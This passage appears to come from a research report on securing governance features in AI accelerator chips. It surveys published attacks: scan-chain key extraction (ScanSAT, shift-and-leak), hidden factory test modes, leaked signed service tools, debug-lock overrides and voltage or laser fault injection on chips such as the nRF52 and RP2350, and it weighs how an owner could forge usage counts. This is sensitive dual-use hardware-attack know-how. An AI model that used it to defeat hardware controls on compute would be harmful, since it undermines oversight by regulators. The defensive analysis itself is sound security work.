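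The circuitry is simple, and it doesn't affect manufacturing test, which stays in test mode throughout. But it makes debugging much harder, because an engineer can't freeze a misbehaving chip and read its state if switching to test mode erases that state.

*New scan attacks against state-of-the-art countermeasures and DFT* (Ali, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2014) describes an attack that gets around this defence by staying in test mode, which avoids the mode change that would make the chip clear its cells. If the cipher's key is still connected during a scan test, the attacker can load a chosen value directly into the cipher's registers, let the logic process it for one clock tick, and shift out a result that depends on the key.

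In *Novel Test-Mode-Only Scan Attack and Countermeasure for Compression-Based Scan Architectures*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2015) present an attack that recovered an AES key within one second. It worked even on a design with test compression, which large chips use to save time on the tester. Compression circuits expand a short input into many chains and combine the chains' outputs, so the attacker never sees individual cells directly. The one-second result suggests that nobody should rely on this mixing for protection, although Ege, Das and colleagues note in *Security of Countermeasures Against State-of-the-Art Differential Scan Attacks* that people had claimed it gave some.

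### Keeping the key out of test mode

A test-mode attack fails if the logic never receives the real key during a test. In 2005, Yang and colleagues proposed ensuring this with a "mirror key register". The cipher takes its key from this register, not directly from the memory that stores the real one. The chip starts in an "insecure" mode, in which scan works normally and testers can load any dummy key. When the chip moves to "secure" mode, it loads the real key into the cipher and disables scan. It can return to insecure mode only after the power is turned off, which erases the cells.

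The additional circuitry is small. The researchers added it to four versions of an AES circuit:

| AES circuit | Original gates | Added gates | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round reused, keys computed on chip | 31,234 | 412 | 1.32% |
| One round reused, keys stored | 30,854 | 412 | 1.34% |
| Ten rounds in hardware, keys computed on chip | 273,187 | 412 | 0.15% |
| Ten rounds in hardware, keys stored | 282,120 | 4,620 | 1.64% |

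The last version needs more added hardware because it uses eleven round keys in every clock cycle, and each needs its own mirror register. Scan can't directly test the circuit that delivers the real key, but a tester can check it by encrypting a known message and comparing the output with the expected result. Coverage of the rest of the cipher should improve, since testers can try many dummy keys.

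The weak point is the handful of control signals that keep scan off in secure mode. The designers acknowledge that a fault injected into one of these signals could expose the key, and they suggest putting several gates in series so that one fault isn't enough. They assumed that attackers can inject faults only at random, but an owner with a laser and plenty of spare chips may be able to aim them more precisely.

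Pearce and colleagues describe mirror key registers and report no attack that breaks them, whereas most other scan defences have been broken. Combining these registers with a reset on every mode change would block both of the routes described so far for extracting the key.

### Blocking read-out and the shift-and-leak attack

Another approach, the "robust design-for-security" architecture, stores each bit of the real key in a special secure cell and stops anyone from reading the scan chain while the key is there. It blocks the scan outputs whenever the chip is outside test mode or has just left a mode in which those cells hold the key. Testers can still shift values in, which they need to do to set up the chip's state for certain tests.

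The key in this case is for logic locking, a technique for preventing piracy. The designer adds gates that make the circuit malfunction unless the chip holds the right key, so a factory that makes unauthorised copies can't sell working chips. Researchers usually assume that an attacker trying to extract the key has a working chip and a complete circuit diagram, obtained by reverse engineering.

Limaye, Sengupta and colleagues (2019), in *Is Robust Design-for-Security Robust Enough?*, defeated the architecture with an attack they call shift-and-leak. It uses the chip's ordinary output pins, which have to keep working. Some cells affect an output directly if certain other cells hold the right values. The attacker loads those values through the open scan input, offset by a few places, then shifts the chain until they reach their proper places and a key bit reaches the cell that affects the output.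 The attacker then switches the chip back to normal operation without giving it a clock tick and reads the key bit on the output pin. Repeating this for other positions reveals most of the key.

Limaye and colleagues tested the attack on eight public benchmark circuits, each with a 128-bit key and five different numbers of scan chains. They recovered about 95% of the key bits on average. In 39 of the 40 cases they found at least 80 bits, which left no more than 48 to guess. They counted those designs as broken. The exception was a circuit with 16 chains, where they found only 36 bits. More chains generally made the attack harder, because each chain was shorter and gave the attacker fewer places to move a key bit. The attack on the largest circuit, which had about 231,000 gates, took 72 minutes.

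Attackers can find the necessary values with the same kind of software that engineers use to generate factory test patterns, so the attack should work better on circuits that are easier to test. This is discouraging for anyone who wants both good testability and an open scan input.

The researchers' fix, mode switch shift disable, also blocks shifting while the chip is outside test mode or has just entered it from normal operation. On six of the circuits, it increased area by an average of 1.65%, compared with 5.15% for the original defence, and reduced test coverage by 0.03%. With the fix in place, the shift-and-leak attack recovered no key bits. The same researchers designed both the attack and the fix, so this result is weaker evidence than a failed attack by someone else.

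### Locking and scrambling the chain

Scan locking is meant to let outside companies test a chip without learning what its cells contain. The designer adds gates that invert some of the bits passing through the scan chain, according to a secret key. The testing company receives patterns that the designer has altered to compensate, and sees altered results.

The simplest version of this defence, which inserts fixed inverters into the scan chain, failed because an attacker can reset the chip, shift out the contents and see where the 0s turn into 1s. In later versions, a key controls the inversions. *Encrypt Flip-Flop* (Karmakar, Chattopadhyay and Kapur, 2018) presented one with low overhead and said it could thwart "all the known attacks".

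Alrahis and colleagues broke it the following year. Their attack, ScanSAT, starts from the observation that a locked chain looks more complicated than it is. Loading a pattern may take hundreds of clock ticks, but in the end each bit has simply passed a certain set of gates. If an odd number of them invert, the bit arrives inverted, and otherwise it arrives unchanged. For cell *i*, that gives

delivered bit = input bit ⊕ (XOR of the key bits on the way to cell *i*)

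and there is a similar equation for the way out. The attacker can therefore replace the entire process of loading, running and unloading with one ordinary logic circuit that has an unknown key as an extra input.

A SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then searches for an input on which at least two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on a real chip and rules out every key that doesn't match the chip's output. The attacker repeats this until only correct keys remain. Because a wrong key bit usually disturbs many cells, each test eliminates a huge number of keys.

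Alrahis and colleagues also attacked two stronger variants. Scrambling uses a key to reorder the cells, so bits come out shuffled. Dynamic locking generates a new key at intervals from a secret starting value, or seed. The researchers tested the hardest setting, in which the key changes after every pattern. Each pattern then reveals a little about one temporary key, and the solver can combine this information across patterns because all the keys come from the same seed.

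| Type of lock | Cases | Patterns needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 128-bit key | 20 | 1 to 19 | 9 seconds to 8 hours |
| Scrambling with a 64-bit key, half with a fixed lock too | 8 | 2 to 13 | 27 seconds to 8.5 hours |
| Changing key from a 128-bit seed | 20 | 1 to 11 | 17 seconds to 2.8 hours |

The researchers report 100% success using a single core of an ordinary desktop processor. That figure includes two dynamic cases in which the solver ran out of time with two and nine bits of the seed missing, though nine missing bits leave only 512 possible seeds.

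The four test circuits had between 16,000 and 231,000 gates, far fewer than an AI accelerator has. The attack took much longer on the largest circuit, and nobody has published a ScanSAT attack on a commercial accelerator. But a governance block would be much smaller than the chip around it, perhaps closer in size to the test circuits, and an attacker might only have to model that block and its part of the chain. Obtaining the circuit diagram is likely to be harder than running the attack, although a government could plausibly do it by photographing the chip layer by layer or stealing the design files.

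Another weakness of scan locking for this purpose is that makers would be tempted to use one key for a whole product line. The altered test patterns depend on the key, so giving each chip its own key would require preparing separate patterns for each chip. With a shared key, an attacker who spent months on a single chip could unlock the scan chains of all the others in the line.

Properly encrypting the scan data is more promising. A cipher on the chip decrypts incoming patterns and encrypts the results, and Alrahis and colleagues list this among the defences that resist ScanSAT. However, it requires dedicated cipher circuits, which they describe as costly, and the testing company may need the key, which could then leak. They also list defences that use physically unclonable functions, which derive the secret from tiny physical differences between chips. Those differences can shift with age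 and temperature, so a genuine chip might sometimes fail its test.

### Leaving the governance block out of scan

A designer can also leave the scan chain out of the sensitive block and test it with built-in self-test (BIST). An attacker then learns only whether the block passed. Alrahis and colleagues expect ScanSAT to fail against BIST for this reason, but they inferred this from the trend in their results and didn't test it.

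A less drastic option is to put the sensitive cells on a separate chain that only the manufacturer can access, as IBM did in a cryptographic processor for its S/390 mainframes. Yang and colleagues object that almost every cell in an encryption chip may hold something related to the key, so this approach would restrict nearly the whole chip. The objection is weaker for an accelerator, where the governance block could be a tiny part of the design.

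Yang and colleagues say that BIST needs more circuitry than scan and finds fewer faults. To estimate roughly how much the lower coverage might matter, suppose that 60% of a maker's chips have no manufacturing defects and that defects fall at random. The average chip then has about 0.51 defects, and a governance block occupying 0.1% of the area would be defective in about 510 chips per million. If scan caught 99.9% of those defects, it would miss about one chip in two million. If BIST caught 90%, it would miss 51 per million, or about five chips in a cluster of 100,000.

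The yield and coverage figures are assumptions, but the result is small compared with the 5,000 defective chips per million that Google finds in its data centres. A functional check at the factory, such as having the block sign a known message, would catch some of the remaining defects. Manufacturing quality is therefore a weak argument for putting scan chains in the governance block.

Debugging is a stronger reason to include scan, since engineers working on the first version of a new security block will want to observe its internal state. They could build scan into early samples and remove it from the production version, but then they would be selling a different chip from the one they tested.

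### Which defences stop forgery

*ARIANNA* (2025), a paper on hiding part of a chip's design in reprogrammable logic, still relies on closing the scan chain. It reviews several attacks that depend on scan access and assumes that designers will either blow fuses after testing or use a secure-scan technique, which it says makes all of those attacks infeasible. This assumption is reasonable for design piracy, but the paper doesn't test it against an owner who is trying to reopen the chain.

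It also doesn't address forgery. The experiments measured only key theft, so the following table gives the likely effect of each defence on forgery, inferred from how the published designs work.

| Defence | Could an owner write chosen values and then run the chip? |
|---|---|
| Fuses on the scan pins | No, unless the owner restores the connection |
| Clearing on a mode change | No, but the clearing could itself erase a usage count |
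| Mirror key registers | Probably, because the design describes no clearing on the way into secure mode |
| Blocked read-out | Yes, because scan input stays open |
| Mode switch shift disable | Yes, by starting the chip in test mode |
| Locked or scrambled chain | Yes, once the owner has extracted the key |
| Encrypted scan data | Depends on the cipher |
| No scan in the governance block | Not inside the block, but possibly in the cells around it |

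Mode switch shift disable shows that a design can protect a key without preventing other data from being altered. It let no key bits through in its designers' tests, but it deliberately allows a tester to load a chosen state in test mode and then start normal operation from that state. The circuit holds back one clock tick so that the ordinary cells keep their loaded values while the real key arrives. This helps testers find faults, but if one of those cells were part of a usage counter, it would also let the owner choose where the count begins.

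Some ciphers encrypt scan data by XORing it with a secret sequence. An attacker can then flip a bit in a scan cell without knowing the key, by flipping the matching bit in the incoming data. To prevent this, the chip would have to authenticate the incoming data as well as decrypt it.

A governance block with no scan chain still has to send its decisions to the rest of the accelerator. If it checks a licence and sends the result to a cell in the arithmetic units, and that cell is in an ordinary scan chain, an owner could overwrite the result without touching the block. The designer would have to keep the cells that receive the block's decisions out of scan too, or clear them whenever the chip leaves test mode and have the chip request the decisions again.

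## Debug ports and manufacturer modes left open

The scan attacks in the research literature mostly ran on emulated chips and benchmark circuits. Products on sale have usually failed in simpler ways. Engineers built an access mode for their own use, and it could still be used after the sale because the maker relied on nobody finding it, because software could turn it back on, or because a service tool or prototype leaked. Most of the well-documented cases concern other kinds of chip, so applying them to AI accelerators is an inference. The exceptions are a few flaws that Nvidia and AMD disclosed in 2025 and 2026.

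### A factory test mode with one shared key

The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures for a particular job. Actel, and later Microsemi, sold it for military and industrial equipment, including weapons, flight controls and nuclear power plants. The model that researchers tested holds about 1.9 million bits of configuration data, which encode the buyer's secret design. Actel promised in its documentation that nobody could read the data back "via JTAG or any other method".

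Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, searched for undocumented JTAG commands. They started with the manufacturer's development software, which produces programming files that list JTAG commands under readable names. They then tried the command codes that the files didn't use. Many of these codes led to working registers, some of which could not be overwritten. The contents of those registers differed from chip to chip, which suggested that the factory had written and locked them.

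One hidden command required a 128-bit key. Attackers often steal such keys by measuring a chip's power consumption while it checks a guess, but the designers had protected this check unusually well. The researchers estimated that standard equipment could detect a difference only when 32 bits of a guess were correct at once. Trying all 2^32 combinations at 15 seconds each would take about 2,000 years. Their own sensor measured a 20 kHz band instead of a 200 MHz one. Because electronic noise grows with the square root of bandwidth, the narrower band alone reduced noise about a hundredfold, and they recovered the key in roughly a day.

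The key unlocked the factory's functions, which let the researchers write to locked registers and the factory's own memory, and read the buyer's design. They also recovered a design from an erased chip. Faint traces of the old data remained in the memory cells, and the researchers could detect them by using another hidden register to adjust the threshold at which the chip reads a cell as 0 or 1.

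Microsemi replied that the key gave access to an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, which it had disabled in all shipped chips. It said that once a customer had programmed a chip, only the customer's passcode could open the facility, and that the highest security setting blocked passcodes altogether. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) reproduces this reply and the researchers' answer. The researchers said that the passcode protected the facility only if the customer also programmed a special fuse, which Microsemi didn't tell customers about. They said they could also extract the passcode and defeat the highest setting by injecting faults. They had found the same factory key in four product families, so a day's work on one chip was enough to unlock chips in all four.

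Microsemi said at the time that it could neither confirm nor deny the findings because the researchers hadn't shared their equipment or technical details, SecurityWeek reported. The company later confirmed that the hidden functions were the factory test interface, according to Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, which makes sabotage an unlikely explanation. Early headlines had blamed China, but the paper did not.

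Skorobogatov and Woods still call the mode a backdoor because it gave access to data that customers had been told nobody could reach. They distinguish it from an ordinary undocumented test command, which leaves the chip's protections in place. If a governance chip had such a mode, a verifying state would see it as a way to rewrite the usage counter and a buyer state would see it as a hidden control, even if the maker added it for an innocent purpose.

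Nobody could fix the chips already sold, because the functions are part of the silicon. Skorobogatov says his team developed techniques that make an attack slower and more expensive, but that only a new chip design can remove the problem. Microchip, which bought Microsemi in 2018, now describes a lock for this kind of access in *Factory Test Mode Access Lock*. The customer can lock the mode with a key, unlock it when a chip needs analysis, or disable it permanently, which rules out failure analysis on that chip.

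This arrangement protects the customer from the manufacturer. But a governance chip has to keep the customer out of the test mode, so the customer's key alone must not open it. Requiring that key along with another party's permission could still reassure a state that buys the chips.

An AI accelerator has little in common with a ProASIC3 except the two things involved in the ProASIC3's failure, a JTAG port and a manufacturer that wants to analyse returned chips. The case is good evidence against relying on secret commands or on one key for a whole product line, but it doesn't show that any AI accelerator has either.

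### Hidden registers in the iPhone

In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered that someone was spying on its employees through their iPhones. The campaign, which it named Operation Triangulation, began with an invisible iMessage that the victim didn't have to open. It used four previously unknown flaws, according to Kaspersky (2023).

One of these flaws gave the attackers control of the memory used by the kernel, the core of the operating system. On recent iPhones, the hardware separately protects the most sensitive parts of that memory. According to Security Affairs, the attackers bypassed this protection with an unknown feature of Apple's chips. They wrote the data, a destination address and a check value to a set of hardware registers, and the chip copied the data to the protected address. Anyone who knew the algorithm could compute the check value without a secret key.

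According to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, an analyst tied the registers to the coprocessor that manages the phone's graphics unit by running a test that made it crash. But the coprocessor's firmware, which Apple doesn't encrypt, contained no reference to them. Kaspersky guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory had used the registers for debugging or testing, or that Apple had included them by mistake. iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones* states the debugging explanation more firmly than the evidence allows. Apple hasn't said what the registers were for, and nobody has explained publicly how the attackers learned about them.

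Apple's July 2023 fix changed the operating system to block access to the registers but left the circuits in place. This works on a phone because Apple controls the operating system and the user wants the protection. An accelerator's owner controls the server's operating system and can modify the driver, so a similar fix would have to go into firmware that the owner can't replace.

Closing the JTAG port wouldn't have stopped this attack either, since the attackers never touched the phone and software on the main processor could reach the registers directly. Anyone checking a governance chip for leftover access would therefore need a complete list of the registers that software can address, as well as the list of JTAG instructions. Apple's own firmware didn't use these registers, so reading it wouldn't have revealed them.

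### Debug that could be switched on after sale

Intel's management engine is a small processor in the company's chipsets that runs its own firmware. It starts before the main processor and can work while the computer is asleep. Intel's engineers can debug it through a USB port, and Intel restricted who could turn on this debug connection.

In 2017 Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy, then at the security company Positive Technologies, found a programming error in the engine's firmware that let them run their own code on it. Because the firmware could enable debugging, their code could too, without having to defeat the port's access check.

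Intel corrected the firmware, but on many of these computers anyone who could rewrite the motherboard's flash memory could put the old version back. A thief or spy would have needed time alone with the machine to do this, which an owner trying to evade a governance function would already have.

A second flaw, CVE-2021-0146, was in the hardware. (CVE numbers identify individual security flaws in a public catalogue.) Intel disclosed in November 2021 that someone with physical access could activate test or debug logic on some running Pentium, Celeron and Atom processors. Ermolov, Goryachy and Dmitry Sklyarov had found it. Positive Technologies warned that a thief could extract the encryption key from a stolen laptop, and that the flaw also exposed a root key used in EPID, Intel's system for letting a processor prove to a remote party that it is genuine. Computer makers distributed the fix as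 a BIOS update. (The BIOS is the firmware that starts the main processor.)

Of these secrets, the EPID key is the most similar to a governance chip's identity key, which location checks depend on. However, the affected processors were inexpensive models for laptops and small devices, and Intel may protect its server chips better.

In a 2024 case, Intel found that some fourth-generation Xeon server processors didn't properly control access to their debug and test interface when using SGX or TDX, features meant to keep data secret even from the person running the machine. The flaw could give a privileged local user more access than they should have, with a high potential impact on both secrecy and integrity, according to GCVE's *CWE-1191*, a page in a public vulnerability database. Xeons of this generation are the main processors in many H100 servers.

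Intel designed SGX and TDX to protect against an administrator with full control of the server, much the same adversary a governance chip faces, but still left a debug weakness. The published description omits how the flaw worked, so it can't be used to judge whether a similar mistake would be likely in an accelerator.

### Signed service tools that leaked

A phone with badly damaged software can't start, so it can't download a repair. Qualcomm's phone chips have an emergency download mode for this. In this mode, the chip's permanent start-up code receives a small program over USB, checks that the phone's maker has signed it, and runs it. Service centres use these programs, known as programmers, to install fresh software.

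Programmer files for many phone models leaked and spread through repair forums. In 2018 Roee Hay and Noam Hadad of Aleph Research showed that some of these files included commands to read and write any memory address. On several phones, the researchers used these commands to run their own code at the highest privilege level. They didn't have to forge a signature because the programmer files were genuine.

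Signing a tool proves who made it, but doesn't control who uses it or limit what it can do once it is running. Phone makers could remove the software commands that put a phone into emergency mode, but on many models people could still enter it through contacts on the circuit board. A leaked tool is also hard to withdraw because the start-up code can't change after manufacture. The code keeps accepting the old tool unless the chip has fuses that record a minimum version and the maker can update them.

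Accelerator makers also need diagnostic tools that work in customers' data centres, and the makers' contractors and server manufacturers may hold copies. If one of those tools could write to any memory address and ran on every chip of a given model, an owner who obtained it could use a script to change usage counters across a whole cluster. Internal software can also leak by accident. Nvidia once mistakenly published a development driver that disabled the company's limit on cryptocurrency mining.

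The phone case is a reason to limit each tool to one job and each permission to a named chip and a fixed period. It is weaker evidence of how often such tools leak from data-centre suppliers, which have far fewer customers and repair shops than phone makers do.

### Prototypes that reach outsiders

Apple's engineers use some iPhones whose fuses leave them in a development state, with many normal protections switched off. Motherboard reported in 2019 that these "dev-fused" phones had reached a grey market, where security researchers and companies bought them for thousands of dollars. Buyers could examine software that is hidden on ordinary iPhones, including the code of the Secure Enclave, the separate processor that guards encryption keys. They used what they learned to look for flaws in retail iPhones.

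Apple later started lending research phones to approved researchers. This gives honest researchers a legal alternative, but it doesn't recover the prototypes already in circulation or help with buyers who want to keep their discoveries secret.

A leaked prototype of a governance chip would be a threat mainly because its owner could study the governance firmware with a debugger, watching a licence check run one instruction at a time, and look for a flaw that also exists in production chips. A few prototypes would add almost nothing to the owner's computing power, but one flaw found with them might be exploitable on all 100,000 chips in a cluster.

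If the maker gave the prototype an identity key that the regulator accepts, the owner could also use the open debug access to make it sign false location or usage reports. The maker can prevent this by giving prototypes keys that the regulator's server always rejects. People could still learn from studying the prototype, because the useful information is in its design and firmware.

A chipmaker can't realistically keep every prototype in-house, because server manufacturers and large customers need engineering samples months before launch to prepare their own products. Nvidia supplied such samples for Blackwell. The first recipients are often the biggest buyers, who under a governance scheme would be among the owners whose tampering the chip has to withstand. Dev-fused iPhones show that prototypes can leak even from a company known for secrecy, but it isn't publicly known whether Nvidia's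 samples give customers debug access.

### The faults that keep recurring

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains a catalogue of weakness types called CWE. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a particular product, while a CWE number identifies the kind of mistake behind it. MITRE's *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025) contains 11 main entries and five additional ones chosen by experts. Two of the main entries and two of the experts' choices are about debug access:

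| Weakness | What goes wrong | Possible result in a governance chip |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1191 (main list) | The debug port doesn't properly check who is using it | An owner connects a debugger and edits the usage counter |
| CWE-1234 (main list) | Debug mode overrides locks on the chip's settings | An owner raises a limit that the firmware had locked |
| CWE-1244 (experts' choice) | The designer gives something sensitive the wrong debug access level | A repair contractor's access extends to the identity key |
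| CWE-1272 (experts' choice) | The chip doesn't clear secrets before its debug or power state changes | A key is still in a register when debugging starts |

CWE-1191 was also on the previous list, published in 2021, while CWE-1234 is new. MITRE's *2025 CWE MIHW Methodology* (2025) explains that the working group behind the 2025 list combined expert opinion with published vulnerabilities because there is so little data on hardware flaws. GCVE has 53 records for CWE-1191 and only eight for CWE-1234, and at least one flaw appears twice in those eight. These numbers are too small to show how common each mistake is. The experts' choices have even less data behind them. MITRE's *2025 CWE MIHW Key Insights* (2025) suggests that companies may not be reporting such weaknesses yet, or may be catching them before the product ships.

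The lock override is the easiest to miss in a review. When a chip starts, trusted firmware writes important settings into registers and then sets a lock bit, which should block further changes until the next reset. In the example circuit in MITRE's *CWE-1234*, the register accepts a new value under this condition:

write requested AND (lock open OR scan mode on OR debug unlocked)

Suppose that the register in a governance chip holds the largest number of operations the owner may run. The firmware sets the limit and locks it, and the owner then tries to raise it:

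| Lock bit | Scan mode | Debug | Is the new limit accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Off | Locked | Yes |
| Set | Off | Locked | No |
| Set | On | Locked | Yes |
| Set | Off | Unlocked | Yes |

The lock bit works correctly in all four rows, but it has no effect in the last two because either of the other conditions is enough on its own. This design makes sense in the laboratory, where testers need to load values into the register and engineers at bring-up need to change a bad setting without rebuilding the firmware. MITRE advises designers to remove these overrides or restrict them to authorised users, and to test the locks both in simulation and on the finished chip.

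MITRE's second example comes from a buggy version of OpenPiton, an open-source processor, used in a hardware-hacking competition. Six registers control which other registers are locked. They return to zero, meaning unlocked, whenever the chip resets. The designers had also connected the JTAG unlock signal to this reset, so starting a debug session removed every lock.

After the debug session ends, the locks stay open until the firmware sets them again, which usually happens only at the next start. An owner could unlock debugging briefly and disconnect, leaving the debug port closed but the chip's settings open to change by anyone with access to the registers. An inspector who checked only that the port was closed would miss this. The fix was to delete one signal from the reset condition.

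A debug port's password check can also be much weaker than its specification suggests. MITRE's *CWE-1191* includes another fault from the same competition, in which the port requires a 512-bit password but uses only 32 bits of it and fills the rest with zeros. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible passwords, which an attacker making 100,000 guesses a second could try in about 12 hours. A related bug allowed unlimited wrong guesses.

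MITRE also warns against treating undocumented registers as protected, which was the mistake in the ProASIC3, and against hiding debug connections in the inner layers of a circuit board. A record from October 2026 shows the risk in two Kasa security cameras, whose manufacturer had cut the debug wiring on the circuit board but hadn't disabled the interface in the chip or its firmware. Someone who opened a camera and repaired the connection could interrupt its start-up and take full control. Accelerator boards are much more complicated, but the owner of a large cluster can afford better technicians than a camera owner can.

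### Servers and GPUs in 2025 and 2026

Debug flaws still turn up in current data-centre hardware. The most relevant are in Nvidia's HGX boards, which carry several connected GPUs, and its DGX servers, which are complete machines built around such boards.

| Disclosed | Part | Flaw | Access needed | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Switch chip linking the GPUs in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell systems | Wrong configuration could allow an unsafe debug level | Local user with low privileges | Denial of service |
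| February 2026 | Firmware of AMD's video decoder | Debug code left active | Local user with low privileges | Reading and writing hardware registers |
| March 2026 | Controller in the network adapter of Nvidia's B300 systems | Lock override (CWE-1234) | Network user with high privileges | Denial of service and data tampering |
| September 2026 | Dell's storage controller for starting a server | Poor access control on the debug interface | Physical access | Unauthorised access |

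The switch-chip flaw affected firmware up to version 1.7.1 on Hopper systems and 1.2.0 on Blackwell systems, according to GCVE (2025). At the same time, Nvidia disclosed a similar flaw in the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-23301*, 2025). Nvidia classifies the B300 flaw as a lock override, according to GCVE's *CWE-1234*.

As in Operation Triangulation, an attacker in the AMD case needs no debug cable. The decoder's firmware accepts commands from ordinary software, and because its debug code was still active, a specially made command could make it read or write hardware registers. An owner who wanted to reach a governance function would look for this kind of small processor, one that has wide access to the chip and takes requests from outside. The published record doesn't identify which registers the decoder could reach.

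A server also contains management controllers, small computers that let operators restart and update it remotely. In September 2025, Nvidia fixed a flaw that gave one of these controllers unauthorised access to the one that manages the GPU board (notice summarised in Vulners' *Security Bulletin*, 2025). The flaw opened a path to the GPU board that bypassed the main operating system, though not through a debug port.

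In 2023, Dell released a BIOS version for 13 models of PowerEdge server with debug code still active, evidently left over from development. The two resulting vulnerability records have severity scores of 3.6 and 7.1 out of 10, and a newer BIOS version removes the flaw.

None of these records describes a way to extract an identity key from an AI accelerator or falsify a usage count. Nvidia rated the switch-chip flaw as having no effect on confidentiality and a low effect on integrity. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed that flaw and the B300 flaw, it knew of no exploitation of either. Of the Nvidia flaws, only the VBIOS one concerns the GPU's own firmware, and its published description is two sentences long. There is direct evidence of mistakes in the debug settings of AI servers, but no public evidence that these mistakes would have given an attacker access to a governance function.

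However, severity scores are a poor guide to that question. The switch-chip and VBIOS flaws each score 4.2, and the B300 flaw scores 5.9. The standard formula gives a lower score to flaws that require physical access or administrator privileges because most attackers have neither, but the owner of a governance chip has both. Companies and agencies that sort flaws by score may therefore leave the ones most useful to an evasive owner until last. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the switch-chip flaw as "deferred", and its *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* (2025) gives no NVD severity assessment.

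Firmware updates have a similar limitation. Nvidia's customers normally want security fixes, and many install them promptly. An owner who benefits from the flaw would keep the old version, or reinstall it if the chip allowed that. These owners could learn from the published fix which version to keep, and that version would remain useful to them unless the chip blocks it or the regulator stops accepting reports from chips running it.

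## Reopening locked debug ports with electrical and laser faults

A debug lock can fail even when the maker has blown the fuse correctly, because the chip has to apply the lock again each time it starts. Its circuits read the fuse, copy the value into a register and use that register to block the port. An error at any of these steps can open the port while the fuse still records the port as locked.

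Fault injection causes such an error deliberately. An attacker can briefly lower the chip's supply voltage, fire an electromagnetic pulse from a small coil, or focus a laser on a few transistors. A voltage drop disturbs everything on the same supply, so the attacker has to time it precisely. An electromagnetic pulse affects a smaller area, and a laser can sometimes change a single bit. Most attempts do nothing or crash the chip, but someone who owns the chip can reset it and try again thousands of times.

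### A five-dollar attack on a Bluetooth chip

Nordic Semiconductor's nRF52 chips, common in Bluetooth products, keep their debug lock setting in flash memory. When the chip powers on, hardware passes this setting to the debug port before the processor runs any code. In *Debug Resurrection on nRF52 Series*, the pseudonymous researcher LimitedResults (2020) located this transfer by monitoring the chip's power consumption, then briefly dropped the voltage while it was happening, which left the port unlocked. The home-made circuit for dropping the voltage cost $5, but the work also needed an oscilloscope and took place over two months.

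The fault had to succeed only once per chip. With the port open, LimitedResults copied the chip's contents, erased the chip, and wrote everything back with the lock setting changed, which left debugging on permanently. The fault timing found on a development board also worked on a Logitech product that used the same chip model.

Nordic Semiconductor's *Informational Notice* (2020) confirmed that the technique worked on the whole nRF52 series, which it described as "not hardened against fault injection techniques". It advised customers to prevent physical access to the chip or to detect when someone opens the product. Only detection could help against the owner of a governance chip, and only if the response didn't depend on the owner.

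Nordic revised at least one chip in the series, although LimitedResults had expected no redesign. According to Nordic Semiconductor's *Informational Notice* (2021), the new nRF52810 leaves the factory locked. Its port opens only if the stored setting holds a particular pattern of 1s and 0s and the firmware also requests access at start-up. The old version's port was unlocked when the setting was all 1s, the normal state of blank flash memory. The new version should therefore resist a fault that only makes the setting read as blank. Nordic kept selling the old version alongside the new one.

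### The RP2350 hacking challenge

The RP2350 is a better test of fault defences because its designers expected this kind of attack. Raspberry Pi launched the microcontroller, which costs about a dollar, in August 2024. The conference talk *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches* calls it one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active protection against faults. The chip stores eight copies of each critical setting, such as "debug disabled", and treats the setting as on if at least three copies are on. Glitch detectors halt the chip when they sense a voltage disturbance. A "redundancy coprocessor" checks important start-up code and adds random delays to make faults harder to time.

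Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from the fuse memory of a locked chip. Nobody succeeded within the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries and paid the full prize for each, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*. Hextree, a security team the company had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) describe all five attacks in *Security through Transparency*.

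Aedan Cullen's attack restored debug access on the RP2350. When the chip starts, a circuit reads its security settings from the fuse memory. To detect power failures, the circuit also reads a known "guard" value close to each important setting, and treats the setting as unreliable if the guard value is wrong. But if the fuse memory loses power, it can keep returning the last value it read successfully. Cullen cut the power just after a guard read, so every later read returned the guard value. The guard checks passed, and the chip used the guard value as its security settings.

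That guard value happened to mean "debug allowed" when the chip interpreted it as settings. It also switched the chip from its Arm cores to its alternative RISC-V cores. Storing eight copies didn't help, because the memory returned the same wrong value for every read, so all eight copies agreed. A guard value that meant "debug disabled" would have made this particular attack fail safely.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) estimates that the equipment for the attack would cost well under $1,000. Muench and colleagues' *USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix* (2025) says the attack also requires irreversible changes to the chip. mkesenheimer's *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico* describes a later, independent replication.

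The other four attacks got at the secret in different ways:

| Found by | Method | What went wrong | Why the defences missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marius Muench | Voltage drop | The chip skipped an instruction and restarted in a mode that runs unsigned code | The detectors were calibrated for a faster clock than the one in use |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser | The chip checked the signature on different data from the code it then ran | The laser fault didn't trigger the voltage detectors |
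| Hextree | Two electromagnetic pulses | The chip failed to lock part of its fuse memory | The pulses were local, and the detectors cover only certain places |
| IOActive | Ion-beam imaging | The stored bits were visible under a microscope | The attack reads the memory cells directly |

In *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures*, IOActive considers the chip's four glitch detectors too few to catch a focused laser. Muench and colleagues explain that the clock mismatch arose because the detectors were set up for 150 MHz, while the USB start-up code runs more slowly.

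IOActive's attack shows that the stored value isn't entirely safe either. Manufacturers have long sold this type of fuse memory as especially hard to read, according to *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025). The attack reveals whether at least one bit in each adjacent pair is a 1, but can't yet determine each bit's value. On a governance chip, it would threaten the identity key but wouldn't open the debug port or alter a counter.

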